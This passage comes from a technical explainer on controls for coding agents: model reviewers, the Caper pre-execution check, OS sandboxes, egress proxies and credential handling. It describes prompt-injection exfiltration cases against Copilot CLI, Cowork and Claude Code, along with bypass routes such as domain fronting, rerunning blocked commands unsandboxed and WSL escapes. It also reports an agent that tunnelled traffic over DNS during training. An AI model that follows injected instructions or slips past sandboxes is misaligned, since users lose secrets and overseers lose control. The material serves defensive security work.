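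With the original requests, the reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions about as often as authorised ones. These results look much worse than Anthropic's 17%, but the reviewers had a harder task. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool's output contained the rule that made the action wrong. The reviewers had to guess what the user meant, as would a person who knew nothing else about the project. The user might have spotted the colleague's files at once.

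The table is also a poor basis for ranking the products. Each reviewer judged its own agent's actions, and the researchers made Codex ask for approval inside its sandbox, which it doesn't normally do. The decisions varied between runs too. Claude Code's reviewer made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes in three rounds on the same 24 actions.

Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model didn't solve the problem. Codex's and Qwen Code's reviewers made slightly more mistakes than before. Claude Code's made far fewer, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 always refused to answer when asked to reconsider an action, and Claude Code blocks an action if it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

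Yang and colleagues got a far larger improvement by adding a sentence to the request that stated which environment, owner and component the agent could change. Both kinds of error fell sharply. When the agents repeated all the tasks with this sentence added, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentence is only a prompt rule, with the weaknesses described earlier, but here it improved both the agents' choices and the review of them. Its wording came from the benchmark's answers, so it was always complete and correct, whereas users will sometimes forget a limit.

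Access to tool outputs also mattered once the scope was clear. In a separate test of several models under one common procedure, reviewers with a stated scope approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. Withholding tool outputs, as Claude Code does, therefore protects the reviewer from injected text but makes it less accurate.

Stating the scope also exposed a weakness in how Codex combines its ratings. In one run, the reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk. It approved 16 of them, usually with a comment that the action was small or reversible. A user who says "only touch my files" probably doesn't expect an exception for small changes to someone else's files.

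None of the out-of-scope actions in this benchmark came from an attacker. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode, but the average success rate in bypass mode was only 0.09%, so the reviewer had little left to catch. The reviewer's effect was easier to see in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review. The test used a common browser tool without either company's own browser protections. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly after the test.

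### Caper: running the command before approving it

A reviewer that reads only a command's text has the same problem as a user who sees `npm test` but not the script it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs the command first and then decides whether to keep the result.

Suppose the agent proposes `make clean`, which runs whatever cleaning steps the project has defined. Caper handles it as follows.

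1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command and its subprocesses read or change, which connections they attempt and what they print. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of important effects. The report might show that the command deleted a folder of temporary build files, or that it also deleted the source code.
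4. A model compares these effects with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The command runs only once, so an approved command can't behave differently on a second run. The report is also small enough for a model to read, with a median size of 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record.

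Caper's developers compared it with six existing systems on two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password or lost data. YoloFS-Ext, which the developers built themselves, has 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these has a harmless version with the same request and command.

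| | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code auto mode, with a substitute reviewer | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Best result among the six existing systems | 14.8% | 35.3% | 0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The system with no false alarms blocked nothing in YoloFS-Ext, so its score in the last column isn't evidence of accuracy. Caper's reviewer needed observed effects to tell the harmless twins from the dangerous versions. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Asking the model to predict the effects from the files reduced harm but left the false alarms at 61.8%. With a record of what had actually happened, they fell to 1.0%.

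The comparison with auto mode used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, so the figures don't describe Claude Code with Anthropic's own models. They do allow a fair test of the method, because the researchers also ran Caper inside Claude Code with the same two models. With the built-in reviewer, 14.8% of the SABER tasks and 62.7% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm. With Caper in its place, those shares fell to 10.0% and 6.9%. Each system attempted each task only once.

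Although Caper improved safety, the agent safely completed fewer tasks on SABER with it (48.6%) than with no approval step (57.4%), partly because the agent more often declined a task or stopped to ask the user. The delay was modest. A decision typically took about three seconds, much the same as without the report, and the sandbox added half a second for an approved command or one and a half seconds for a blocked one.

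Caper can still be fooled. A malicious script may detect that it is running in a test container, or wait until a later date to do harm. An attacker could also split a harmful change across several commands that each look innocent, or write text meant to mislead the model that reads the report. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to Caper in these ways.

Restoring the snapshot brings back only the container's files. Wu and colleagues say it can't undo network requests, changes to remote services, or processes the command has started. If a command has already sent a password to another server or deleted a cloud database, the reviewer's refusal comes too late. Caper therefore blocks outside connections during the trial run and reports only the attempt. A command meant to change something remote, such as a deployment, fails without the network, which leaves the reviewer with little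 to judge.

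## How operating-system sandboxes bind commands and their subprocesses

Command rules and reviewers usually check a command once, before it runs. An operating-system sandbox restricts the command while it runs, because the kernel enforces limits that the harness sets beforehand.

### How a sandboxed command starts

If the sandbox is on, the harness doesn't start the shell directly. On macOS and Linux the process looks roughly like this:

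1. The harness turns the user's settings into a list of limits, such as the folders a command may write to.
2. It starts a small launcher program and gives it the limits and the command.
3. The launcher asks the kernel to apply the limits to the launcher's own process.
4. The launcher starts the shell, which is therefore already restricted when it reads the first word of the command.
5. The kernel passes the same limits on to every program the shell starts, and to every program those programs start.

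A sandboxed process can't lift the limits on itself or its subprocesses. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), nono, an open-source sandbox for agents, sets limits that last as long as the process does. An attacker who takes over a sandboxed test runner gets only the test runner's access, unless the attacker also escapes through the kernel or a program outside the sandbox.

### What each operating system restricts

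On macOS, agents use **Seatbelt**, which checks each operation a process attempts against a profile of allowed and forbidden operations. Codex and Gemini CLI apply their profiles through `sandbox-exec`, which comes with macOS. A profile can forbid writing outside the workspace, opening network connections, or sending Apple Events, the messages that let one Mac program control another. The usual Mac folders are still visible to the command, but operations the profile forbids fail.

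On Linux, **bubblewrap** isolates the command using namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own version of something programs normally share. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex uses separate namespaces for the network and the list of running processes, and a mostly read-only view of the file system. The command has no direct network connection and can't see or stop the user's other programs.

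To stop a command from creating a protected file that doesn't exist yet, Claude Code's bubblewrap sandbox puts an empty read-only file in its place and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session first, the empty file stays behind, and Claude Code may later fail to save the user's permission choices there. Anthropic's `claude doctor` command lists these leftover files.

Bubblewrap also needs the system's permission to create namespaces. Ubuntu 24.04 and later block this by default, so users have to add an exception. According to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026, Codex shows a warning at startup if bubblewrap is missing or can't create the namespace it needs.

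Linux also has two narrower mechanisms. **Landlock** lets a program without administrator rights give up access to files outside chosen folders. nono uses it, and Codex keeps it as an older fallback. **seccomp** filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It can block a whole type of request, such as opening a certain kind of connection, but it can't tell one file path from another, so the two work well together. NVIDIA uses both in OpenShell, its open-source environment for running agents.

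On Windows, every process has a token that records whose authority it runs under, and files have access control lists that specify who may read or change them. Codex runs commands with a **restricted token**, which lacks some of the user's rights, and adjusts the access control lists to match. Windows then blocks the restricted process from making some writes that the user could make. Subprocesses normally receive a copy of the token. Gemini CLI also uses restricted tokens. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows, but its Linux sandbox works in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

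### A test script that writes outside the workspace

Suppose a developer has two projects, `~/code/shop` and `~/code/billing`, and asks an agent to run the shop's tests. A setup script first resets a file of sample data. Someone has moved that file, and the script's outdated path now leads to `~/code/billing/data.json`, which holds real settings.

The developer uses an instruction file to tell the agent to change only the shop project. A path check stops the edit tool from changing files outside the workspace, and a rule allows `npm test`. The sandbox permits writing only in the workspace and a temporary folder.

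| Control | What it has to work with | Effect on the write |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only rule | The model's own understanding of `npm test`, which doesn't mention the billing project | None |
| Path check in the edit tool | Nothing, because the model called the shell tool | None |
| Command rule | The text `npm test`, which matches the allow rule | None |
| OS sandbox | A request from a running process to open the billing file for writing | The kernel refuses it |

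A careful model might read the setup script first and notice the wrong path, but nothing requires it to. The edit tool's check would have worked if the model had tried to change the billing file with that tool. The command rule worked as the developer specified, because it allowed the tests to run.

The kernel has information that the other controls lack, because by the time the request reaches it, the shell has started npm, npm has started the script, and the script has worked out the full path. The kernel can apply the rule whatever the script is for. It also follows any links in the path first, so it treats a request through a link from the shop project to the billing folder as a request for the billing folder. A harness that checks paths itself has to resolve links first too, and Anthropic warns that checking the path before resolving them lets a link lead out of an authorised folder.

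The script stops with an error, typically "Read-only file system" on Linux or "Operation not permitted" on macOS. The harness sends the error message to the model, which can then correct the path. If the outdated path had pointed to the shop's own source code, the sandbox would have allowed the write.

### Programs that don't inherit the limits

A sandboxed process passes its restrictions only to the programs it starts. A program already running outside the sandbox keeps its own access, and a sandboxed command may be able to send it a request.

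The `docker` command, which runs software in containers, sends its requests through a Unix socket (a connection between programs on the same machine) to a background service with far more authority. Anthropic warns that giving sandboxed commands access to this socket effectively gives them access to the whole machine. Apple Events create a similar problem on macOS, because a command could use them to launch another application that has no sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks them by default.

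On WSL2, a sandboxed command may be able to run programs outside the sandbox even if the user hasn't allowed it to. When a Linux command starts a Windows program, WSL passes the request to Windows through a Unix socket, and the program runs outside the Linux sandbox. Claude Code can block this only if the user has installed its optional seccomp filter.

### What the sandbox leaves out

*Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had built-in sandboxes by October 2026, but that these sandboxes had gaps. The gaps depend mainly on which processes the harness puts inside the sandbox.

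In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, including those from subagents. Anthropic's documentation from October lists what runs outside it:

- the built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files and for fetching web pages
- hooks and local MCP servers
- helper programs, such as the language servers that check code and the command that fills in the status line
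- most commands that the user types directly at Claude Code's `!` prompt

The built-in tools follow permission rules. Hooks, local MCP servers and helper programs run with the user's full access. The harness also runs outside the sandbox because it has to determine which commands to sandbox.

Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer by default, and the `denyRead` setting blocks chosen paths. But Anthropic states that `denyRead` doesn't stop the built-in Read tool. If a user adds a folder of private notes to the list, `cat` and Python scripts can't read it, but Claude can still open the notes with the Read tool if the permission rules allow it.

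Claude Code adds the paths in its Read deny rules to the sandbox's restrictions, so when the sandbox is on, these rules apply to shell commands as well as the Read tool. Without the sandbox, they can't stop a script from opening a denied file directly. In either case, they don't apply to an MCP server that reads files.

Codex applies its limits more widely. According to OpenAI, they cover the built-in file operations as well as the commands Codex starts. They do not cover MCP servers. Users can also create a profile that makes particular files unreadable but leaves the rest of the workspace writable.

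### When a blocked command runs again without the sandbox

Some legitimate programs don't work in a sandbox. Anthropic's documentation lists `docker` and Watchman, a file-watching service that the test runner Jest can use. Claude Code therefore lets the model ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. The permission mode normally determines who decides whether to allow it.

| Permission mode | What happens to the second attempt |
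|---|---|
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | The user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. |
| Auto | A model reviewer decides. |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses. |
| Bypass | The command runs without a prompt. |

Anthropic says that an allow rule matching the command also approves the second attempt, so the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt.

This could undo the protection in the test-script example. The sandbox blocks the write to the billing project, and the tests fail. If Claude attributes the failure to the sandbox and asks to run `npm test` again outside the sandbox, the developer's allow rule approves the request, and the script overwrites the file. The rule may have been unnecessary, because `npm test` would have run without a prompt in the sandbox's auto-allow mode.

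Users can prevent this by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, labeled strict sandbox mode in the settings panel. Claude Code then ignores requests to leave the sandbox. Users who still want to allow some of these requests can add an ask rule for them, which prompts the user even in bypass mode and takes precedence over an allow rule.

Even in strict mode, commands can run outside the sandbox in two cases. If the sandbox can't start, commands run unsandboxed unless `failIfUnavailable` is enabled. Commands listed in `excludedCommands` also always run outside the sandbox. A line with several commands leaves the sandbox only if every command matches the list, so an entry for `docker compose` doesn't release an `npm` command joined to it. However, an excluded program has the user's full access and may act on files the agent has just written.

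Organisations can enforce all of this through managed settings. If a policy turns the sandbox on and sets both options, Claude Code exits on any machine where the sandbox can't run, including any that runs Claude Code natively on Windows.

### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the October 2025 article that introduced its sandboxing feature, reports that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in the company's internal usage. The article doesn't give the number of users, the kind of work they did or how Anthropic made the comparison.

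The 84% figure counts interruptions, not how well the sandbox protects users. Claude Code also offers a mode with the same file and network limits in which commands still go through the usual approval process. That mode gives users the sandbox's full protection with little or no reduction in prompts. The 84% therefore reflects Anthropic's decision to let sandboxed commands run without asking, and how much of its employees' work fits inside the limits.

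Fewer prompts could improve safety if people pay more attention to the ones that remain. Anthropic's later study of professional testers somewhat supports this, but even testers who had answered few prompts usually approved the dangerous command. Most of the safety benefit therefore has to come from the sandbox's limits. But some harmful commands that used to trigger a prompt, such as one that deletes the project's source code, may now run without one.

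Anthropic's current documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary", and one reason is that some tools run outside it. The article's claim that the sandbox ensures "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated" is therefore too strong.

The saving may also differ now that auto mode sends most requests to a model reviewer. In that mode, the sandbox mainly reduces the number of model reviews and adds a limit that still applies when the reviewer makes a mistake.

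### Containers and virtual machines

Developers can close many of the gaps by running the whole agent, along with its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers, inside a container or virtual machine (VM). A container gives the agent a separate file system but shares the host's kernel. A VM behaves like a separate computer and has its own kernel.

Pillar Security, which examined 14 sandboxes for coding agents, notes that a kernel exploit breaks the boundary of an ordinary container. gVisor reduces this risk by handling system calls before they reach the host's kernel, but it must itself be free of serious errors. Small virtual machines called microVMs provide the strongest isolation, and they no longer have to be slow to start. One service starts them in about 150 milliseconds, compared with about 90 for another company's containers.

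| | OS sandbox around commands | Container around the agent | VM around the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The host's | The host's | Its own |
| Files the agent can reach | Most of the user's files, mainly for reading | Its own, plus any folders the user shares | Its own, plus any folders the user shares |
| Built-in file tools | Depends on the product | Inside | Inside |
| The write to the billing project | The kernel refuses it | Can't reach the real file unless the user shared that folder | Can't reach the real file unless the user shared that folder |

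According to Pi's documentation, changes in a writable shared folder go straight through to the host, so a VM doesn't protect the workspace from the agent. It also doesn't protect credentials that the user passes in. An agent with too many permissions still holds "every key it was handed", according to Help Net Security.

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), published by the security company Kudelski Security on 23 November, compares the sandboxing tools nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell, which set quite different kinds of boundary. nono restricts the agent through the host's kernel, while Docker Sandboxes use microVMs. Docker has also offered its sandboxes on its own servers since September, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026). A developer who mainly fears accidental deletions may find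 nono sufficient, but one who runs code from strangers has more reason to want a microVM's separate kernel.

Anthropic chose a virtual machine (VM) for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Anthropic reasoned that Cowork's users often can't judge a shell command, so relying on their approval would protect them poorly. The VM has its own Linux kernel and contains only Claude's configuration folder and the folders the user has selected. The user's credentials stay outside the VM, in the computer's password store.

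In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the VM, and no outside process could authorize a command to run outside it. This was stricter than Claude Code's arrangement, but any failure while the VM was starting made Cowork unusable. Anthropic later moved the loop outside the VM, so Claude can still respond and help fix the problem. The code that Claude runs stays inside, and Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal.

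Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM. They were difficult to inspect there and sometimes broke when the VM was updated, and some needed to reach a database or another program on the host. They now run with access to the computer, like any other installed software, and administrators decide which ones to permit. As a result, the product has some of the same gaps as Claude Code's sandbox, even though it was designed around a VM.

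Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option stops an agent from deleting files it can edit, which ordinary workspace limits allow. The agent can still erase a file's contents by editing it.

Isolation also prevents the security software that companies install on employees' computers from monitoring activity inside the VM, which appears as a single process. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

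*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes prototypes from the software company Prime Radiant that keep the agent on the host and send its commands to a separate Linux sandbox. They work with Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The simplest runs an emulated computer inside Node.js, so the user needs no other software. Willison prefers this arrangement because the agent can't modify its own environment and the boundary is easier to audit. However, anything the harness does on the host remains outside the sandbox. Pi's documentation describes the same problem with its own version, in which the built-in tools run in a microVM but tools from other extensions stay on the host unless their authors redirect them.

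### Pi's case against partial sandboxes

Pi's developers leave out a built-in sandbox because users could mistake a partial one for a real boundary. Pi's creator, Zechner (2025), was blunter in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, calling other agents' security measures "mostly security theater". Zechner argued that once an agent can read private data, run code and use the network, developers can only block routes for stealing data one at a time. Cutting off the network would work but would make the agent mostly useless.

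According to its developer, rhnvrm, a third-party extension for Pi uses bubblewrap to make shell commands read-only but doesn't affect Pi's edit and write tools. On macOS and Windows, it shows a warning and runs commands without restrictions. A user who doesn't read the documentation could easily and mistakenly believe that the agent can't change any files.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, published in September 2026, tested how much imperfect sandboxes help. TNG gave agents a project with fake secrets and told them to break out of four sandboxes: Claude Code's, nono and two that TNG developed. It tried six kinds of attack, including reading secrets, writing outside the project and sending data out. The agents ran in bypass mode, so only the sandbox could stop them.

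None of the sandboxes blocked everything. Claude Code's sandbox blocked writes well but left reads and network access open, and the agent sent a complete `.env` file to an outside server. Bypass mode helps explain the open network, because in that mode the sandbox allows connections to unlisted sites unless the user has set a strict list. On Linux, nono couldn't block access to an individual file inside a permitted folder. The agent deleted the whole file system of TNG's container, but the host was unharmed.

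TNG concluded that each of the four was better than no sandbox. The results are a poor basis for ranking the tools, because TNG's own products were among them and it doesn't say how often it repeated each attack. The stolen `.env` file supports Zechner's claim that partial limits often fail to keep data secret. The blocked writes are evidence against Zechner's other claim, that the limits are theatre, because stopping an agent from damaging other projects doesn't require cutting off the network.

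Willison replies that a sandbox is more reliable than a model reviewer such as auto mode because it doesn't depend on a model judging each action correctly. Willison considers this especially important for people who use smaller or cheaper models, which make more mistakes and are easier to attack with prompt injection.

Pi's current position is closer to that of these critics than Zechner's article suggests. Pi's safety guide from October 2026 tells users to treat generated commands as untrusted and recommends running all of Pi inside a container, virtual machine or sandbox as "usually the strongest practical option". The remaining disagreement is mostly about defaults. A built-in sandbox with clearly stated gaps would prevent some damage for new users who never read the guide, including the write to the billing project.

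### How agents perform under enforced limits

Strict limits also make some work harder. *Permission Denied* (August 2026) measured this effect for 12 combinations of a model and a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex. Each combination attempted the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times at each of three levels of restriction.

At the open level, the agent had administrator rights and unrestricted access to files and the network. At the middle level, it ran as an ordinary user. The strictest level, which drew on security controls published by the US standards agency NIST, allowed connections only to a fixed list of sites, made system folders read-only and blocked every way of regaining administrator rights. All these limits applied to the whole agent, not just its shell commands.

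Before each run, the researchers checked that the limits worked. Some tests attempted a forbidden action directly. Others tried to get around the limits, for example through nested shells, or checked that a child process had inherited them. A third set confirmed that permitted actions still worked, since a sandbox that blocks everything would also pass the other tests. If a required test failed, they discarded the environment and built a new one, so no agent ran with a limit missing.

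For a simpler check in Claude Code, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file in the home folder, which the sandbox should block. Creating the file from the `!` prompt doesn't test the sandbox, because commands typed there usually run outside it.

Under the strictest limits, success rates fell for every combination, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and average costs rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but by far the largest rise in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate and cost 21% more. Each task was attempted only three times, so small differences between models mean little.

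Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest limits because they required a forbidden action. The table shows the results for the other 82.

| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strictest limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights lowered the success rate by 5.6 points, and all the further limits on files, the network and privileges lowered it by another 1.8. Developers normally run coding agents as ordinary users anyway, so the 1.8-point drop is probably the better guide to how much a local sandbox would affect their agents, though their setups may differ a good deal from the benchmark's.

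The agents rarely gave up. The researchers looked more closely at two tasks, reading 200 restricted runs by Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent tried workarounds, such as building a missing tool from source code when a download failed. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

Blocked connections led to the most repeated attempts. In runs where an agent hit the network limit, it made an average of 10.5 refused attempts, compared with 1.4 in runs where it tried to use privileges it didn't have. The agents weren't told the limits and had to infer them from error messages. A harness such as Codex, which describes its sandbox to the model, might prevent some of these attempts, but the study didn't test that.

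The extra difficulty came mostly from the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was about 2.6 times as high. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. A team can use the same method before introducing a sandbox by running its usual builds and tests under the proposed limits to see which fail.

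## Network limits and the protection of credentials

By default, commands in the Claude Code and Codex sandboxes can read most of the user's files, including those containing passwords and cloud keys. Limiting network access can protect these secrets by preventing commands from sending them to an attacker.

*Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test by Adversa AI in which GitHub's Copilot CLI read a secret and sent it to an outside server. The agent was running without approval prompts when it read a web page with hidden instructions, and the contents of the project's `.env.prod` file reached the server 28 seconds later. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts and two others refused, so the user's safety depended on which model the session used. GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability because the user had chosen to show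 the agent untrusted content.

Network limits are less secure without file limits. Since version 2.1.216, Claude Code users can turn off the sandbox's file limits and keep its network limits. Anthropic warns that a command could then edit a shell startup file or Claude Code's own settings to give itself wider access on the next run.

### How an egress proxy works

The usual design cuts a sandboxed command off from the network and leaves it one way out, through a proxy, which is a program that forwards requests. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the command can't change its rules. Suppose a command in Claude Code's sandbox downloads a package. According to Anthropic's documentation for versions up to 2.1.285, the request goes through these steps:

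1. **The operating system blocks direct connections.** On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no link to the user's network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. Subprocesses inherit the block.
2. **The program contacts the proxy.** Claude Code sets environment variables with the proxy's address, which npm, curl and git over HTTPS all follow.
3. **The proxy checks the hostname,** here `registry.npmjs.org`, against the lists of allowed and denied domains.
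4. **The proxy looks up the address.** It refuses a name that leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses, such as the one where cloud servers fetch information about themselves.
5. **The proxy opens the connection** and relays the encrypted data without reading it.

The first step makes the others enforceable, because a program that ignores the environment variables gets no connection. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` ignore these variables, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox even if the user has allowed the host.

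Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new host, and the user can allow that host for the session or permanently. In auto mode, since version 2.1.271, Claude lists the extra hosts each command needs, and the model reviewer judges them together with the command. Approval of a host applies only to that command. Bypass mode allows unlisted hosts, but if the user sets `strictAllowlist`, the proxy blocks them in every mode.

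Codex turns off network access for commands by default. OpenAI's documentation describes two separate settings, and a user who changes only the first gives commands access to the whole internet.

| Network access for commands | `network_proxy` | What a sandboxed command can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off (default) | Off or on | Nothing |
| On | Off (default) | Any address |
| On | On | Only the domains the user has allowed |

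Like the sandbox's file limits, Claude Code's `allowedDomains` setting applies only to commands, not to the built-in web-fetching tool or local MCP servers. GitHub says the firewall for its Copilot cloud agent also does not cover MCP servers, or the setup steps that prepare the agent's environment. The harness's own traffic to its vendor is also outside the limit unless the user sandboxes the whole agent, in which case the list of allowed domains must include the vendor's hosts.

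### Where the filter can fail

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the hostname that the program gives it. A program can exploit this through domain fronting, in which it names an allowed host but addresses its encrypted request to a different site on the same shared infrastructure. Anthropic advises users who need a stronger guarantee to run a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. The administrator then has to configure the sandbox to trust that proxy's security certificate.

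Data can also leave by a route that the filter doesn't cover. *Tracekit Box* (2026) recounts a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which no attacker was involved. During training, a sandboxed agent contacted a chatbot on the internet by hiding its traffic in requests to DNS, the system that translates hostnames into addresses. Claude Code's design should close this route for sandboxed commands, because they can't send DNS requests directly and the proxy looks up a name only after it has passed the list.

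Codex also checks whether an allowed domain name resolves to a private address, but whoever controls the domain can change the DNS answer between the check and the connection. OpenAI says the check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and recommends adding controls at a lower level of the network if hostile DNS is a concern.

The proxy's code may have bugs. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two in Claude Code. The first made the sandbox allow all traffic when a setting was meant to block it, and Anthropic fixed it on 26 November 2025. In the second, a mismatch like those in command rules, the filter and the operating system read the same hostname differently, so the filter approved a connection to an allowed site but the operating system connected to a different one. Anthropic says it fixed this in version 2.1.88, released on 31 March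 2026. Aonan Guan, a researcher who reported the second flaw, complained that the release notes didn't mention it.

### When the user pastes in the attack

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, described earlier, an employee pasted a prompt into Claude Code, which sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic, the prompt also told Claude to encode the credentials file before sending it.

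An approval request would have gone to the same employee who had just accepted the task as routine. A careful reader might have caught the step, but most of the professional testers in Anthropic's later study approved a plainly dangerous command even though nobody had tricked them.

Checking user intent also fails, because the action matched the request. Anthropic notes that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. A reviewer can do better with a fixed rule about the action itself, such as auto mode's rule against sending secrets to outside services even at the user's request. But the reviewer still has to recognise that the encoded text is a secret.

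Limits on file access and outbound network traffic can stop such an attack no matter who wrote the request, but Claude Code's default sandbox settings might not have been enough. By default, a sandboxed command can read the credentials file, and if it tries to contact an unlisted address in Manual mode, Claude Code asks the deceived employee whether to allow the connection. A strict allowlist would block the connection without asking, and a Read deny rule for the credentials folder would stop Claude from reading the credentials at all.

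Anthropic staff later shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, where a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read the messages. The staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### A leak through an approved domain

Even a strict allowlist has to include the services the agent needs. Claude Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API, so its proxy allowed `api.anthropic.com`. On 14 January, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security company PromptArmor had found a way to send files out through that domain.

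According to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a kind of password for programs. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list, and the files went to the attacker's Anthropic account.

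Anthropic used to think of the list as a filter on destinations, but now prefers to think of each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there. In this case, permission to call the model also let the agent upload files to any customer's account.

A developer may allow `github.com` so that the agent can download a library, but people also use the site to publish code and post comments. Docker warns in its sandbox documentation that agents could use such broad domains to send data out.

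Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

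This fix works well for one domain, and it was possible because Anthropic both runs the service and issues the token. A developer who allows access to GitHub has no equivalent check unless a decrypting proxy or a gateway provides one. The proxy's position may also be a weakness, because code that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

A proxy can also restrict which functions of a service an agent may use. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes SplitBench, which tests coding agents and sends their model requests through a separate relay. By default, the relay forwards only requests for the model's output. This blocks the provider's file storage, as well as tools such as web search that run on the provider's servers and so never pass through the local proxy. On other domains that a task allows, the agent can still use the whole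 service.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

An agent can't send a secret it never has, even through an allowed domain. A user can start by blocking the agent's access to files that hold credentials and removing secrets from environment variables, which programs normally pass on to the programs they start.

Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting does both for sandboxed commands, but it protects only what the user names, because Anthropic provides no built-in list. Another setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, removes credentials from the environment of every subprocess, whether or not the sandbox is on.

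Codex users can block `.env` files with a permission profile and also filter environment variables. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes an automatic filter for variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, which users can keep on with `ignore_default_excludes = false`. They can also start from an empty environment and add only the variables a task needs, which is safer because a name-based filter would probably miss a database password in `DATABASE_URL`.

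Removing a credential also causes commands that need it to fail. Claude Code can instead **mask** the credential by giving the command a placeholder. When the command sends a request to a permitted host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. A command that prints or logs the variable exposes only the placeholder.

Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic to make the replacement. If the user doesn't specify which hosts may receive a credential, the proxy will send it to any host in `allowedDomains`. For a file, the user can supply a pattern that marks the secret part. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default skips the entry and leaves the real file readable on Linux. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead of masking it, so tools that log in with that file stop working in the sandbox.

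Another approach keeps credentials outside the sandbox from the beginning. Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers, handles git this way. Anthropic's article from October 2025 describes what happens when the agent pushes code:

1. The git program inside the sandbox logs in to a proxy with a credential made for this limited purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and checks what the agent is trying to do, for example whether it is pushing only to the configured branch.
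3. The proxy attaches the user's real token and sends the request to GitHub.

The check in the second step matters as much as hiding the token. Without the check, an agent can misuse a credential it can't read, because the proxy adds the credential to harmful requests as well as useful ones. If PocketOS had kept its powerful Railway token in a proxy that only added credentials, the agent could still have deleted the database. Preventing that would have required a proxy rule against deletions or a token with fewer permissions.

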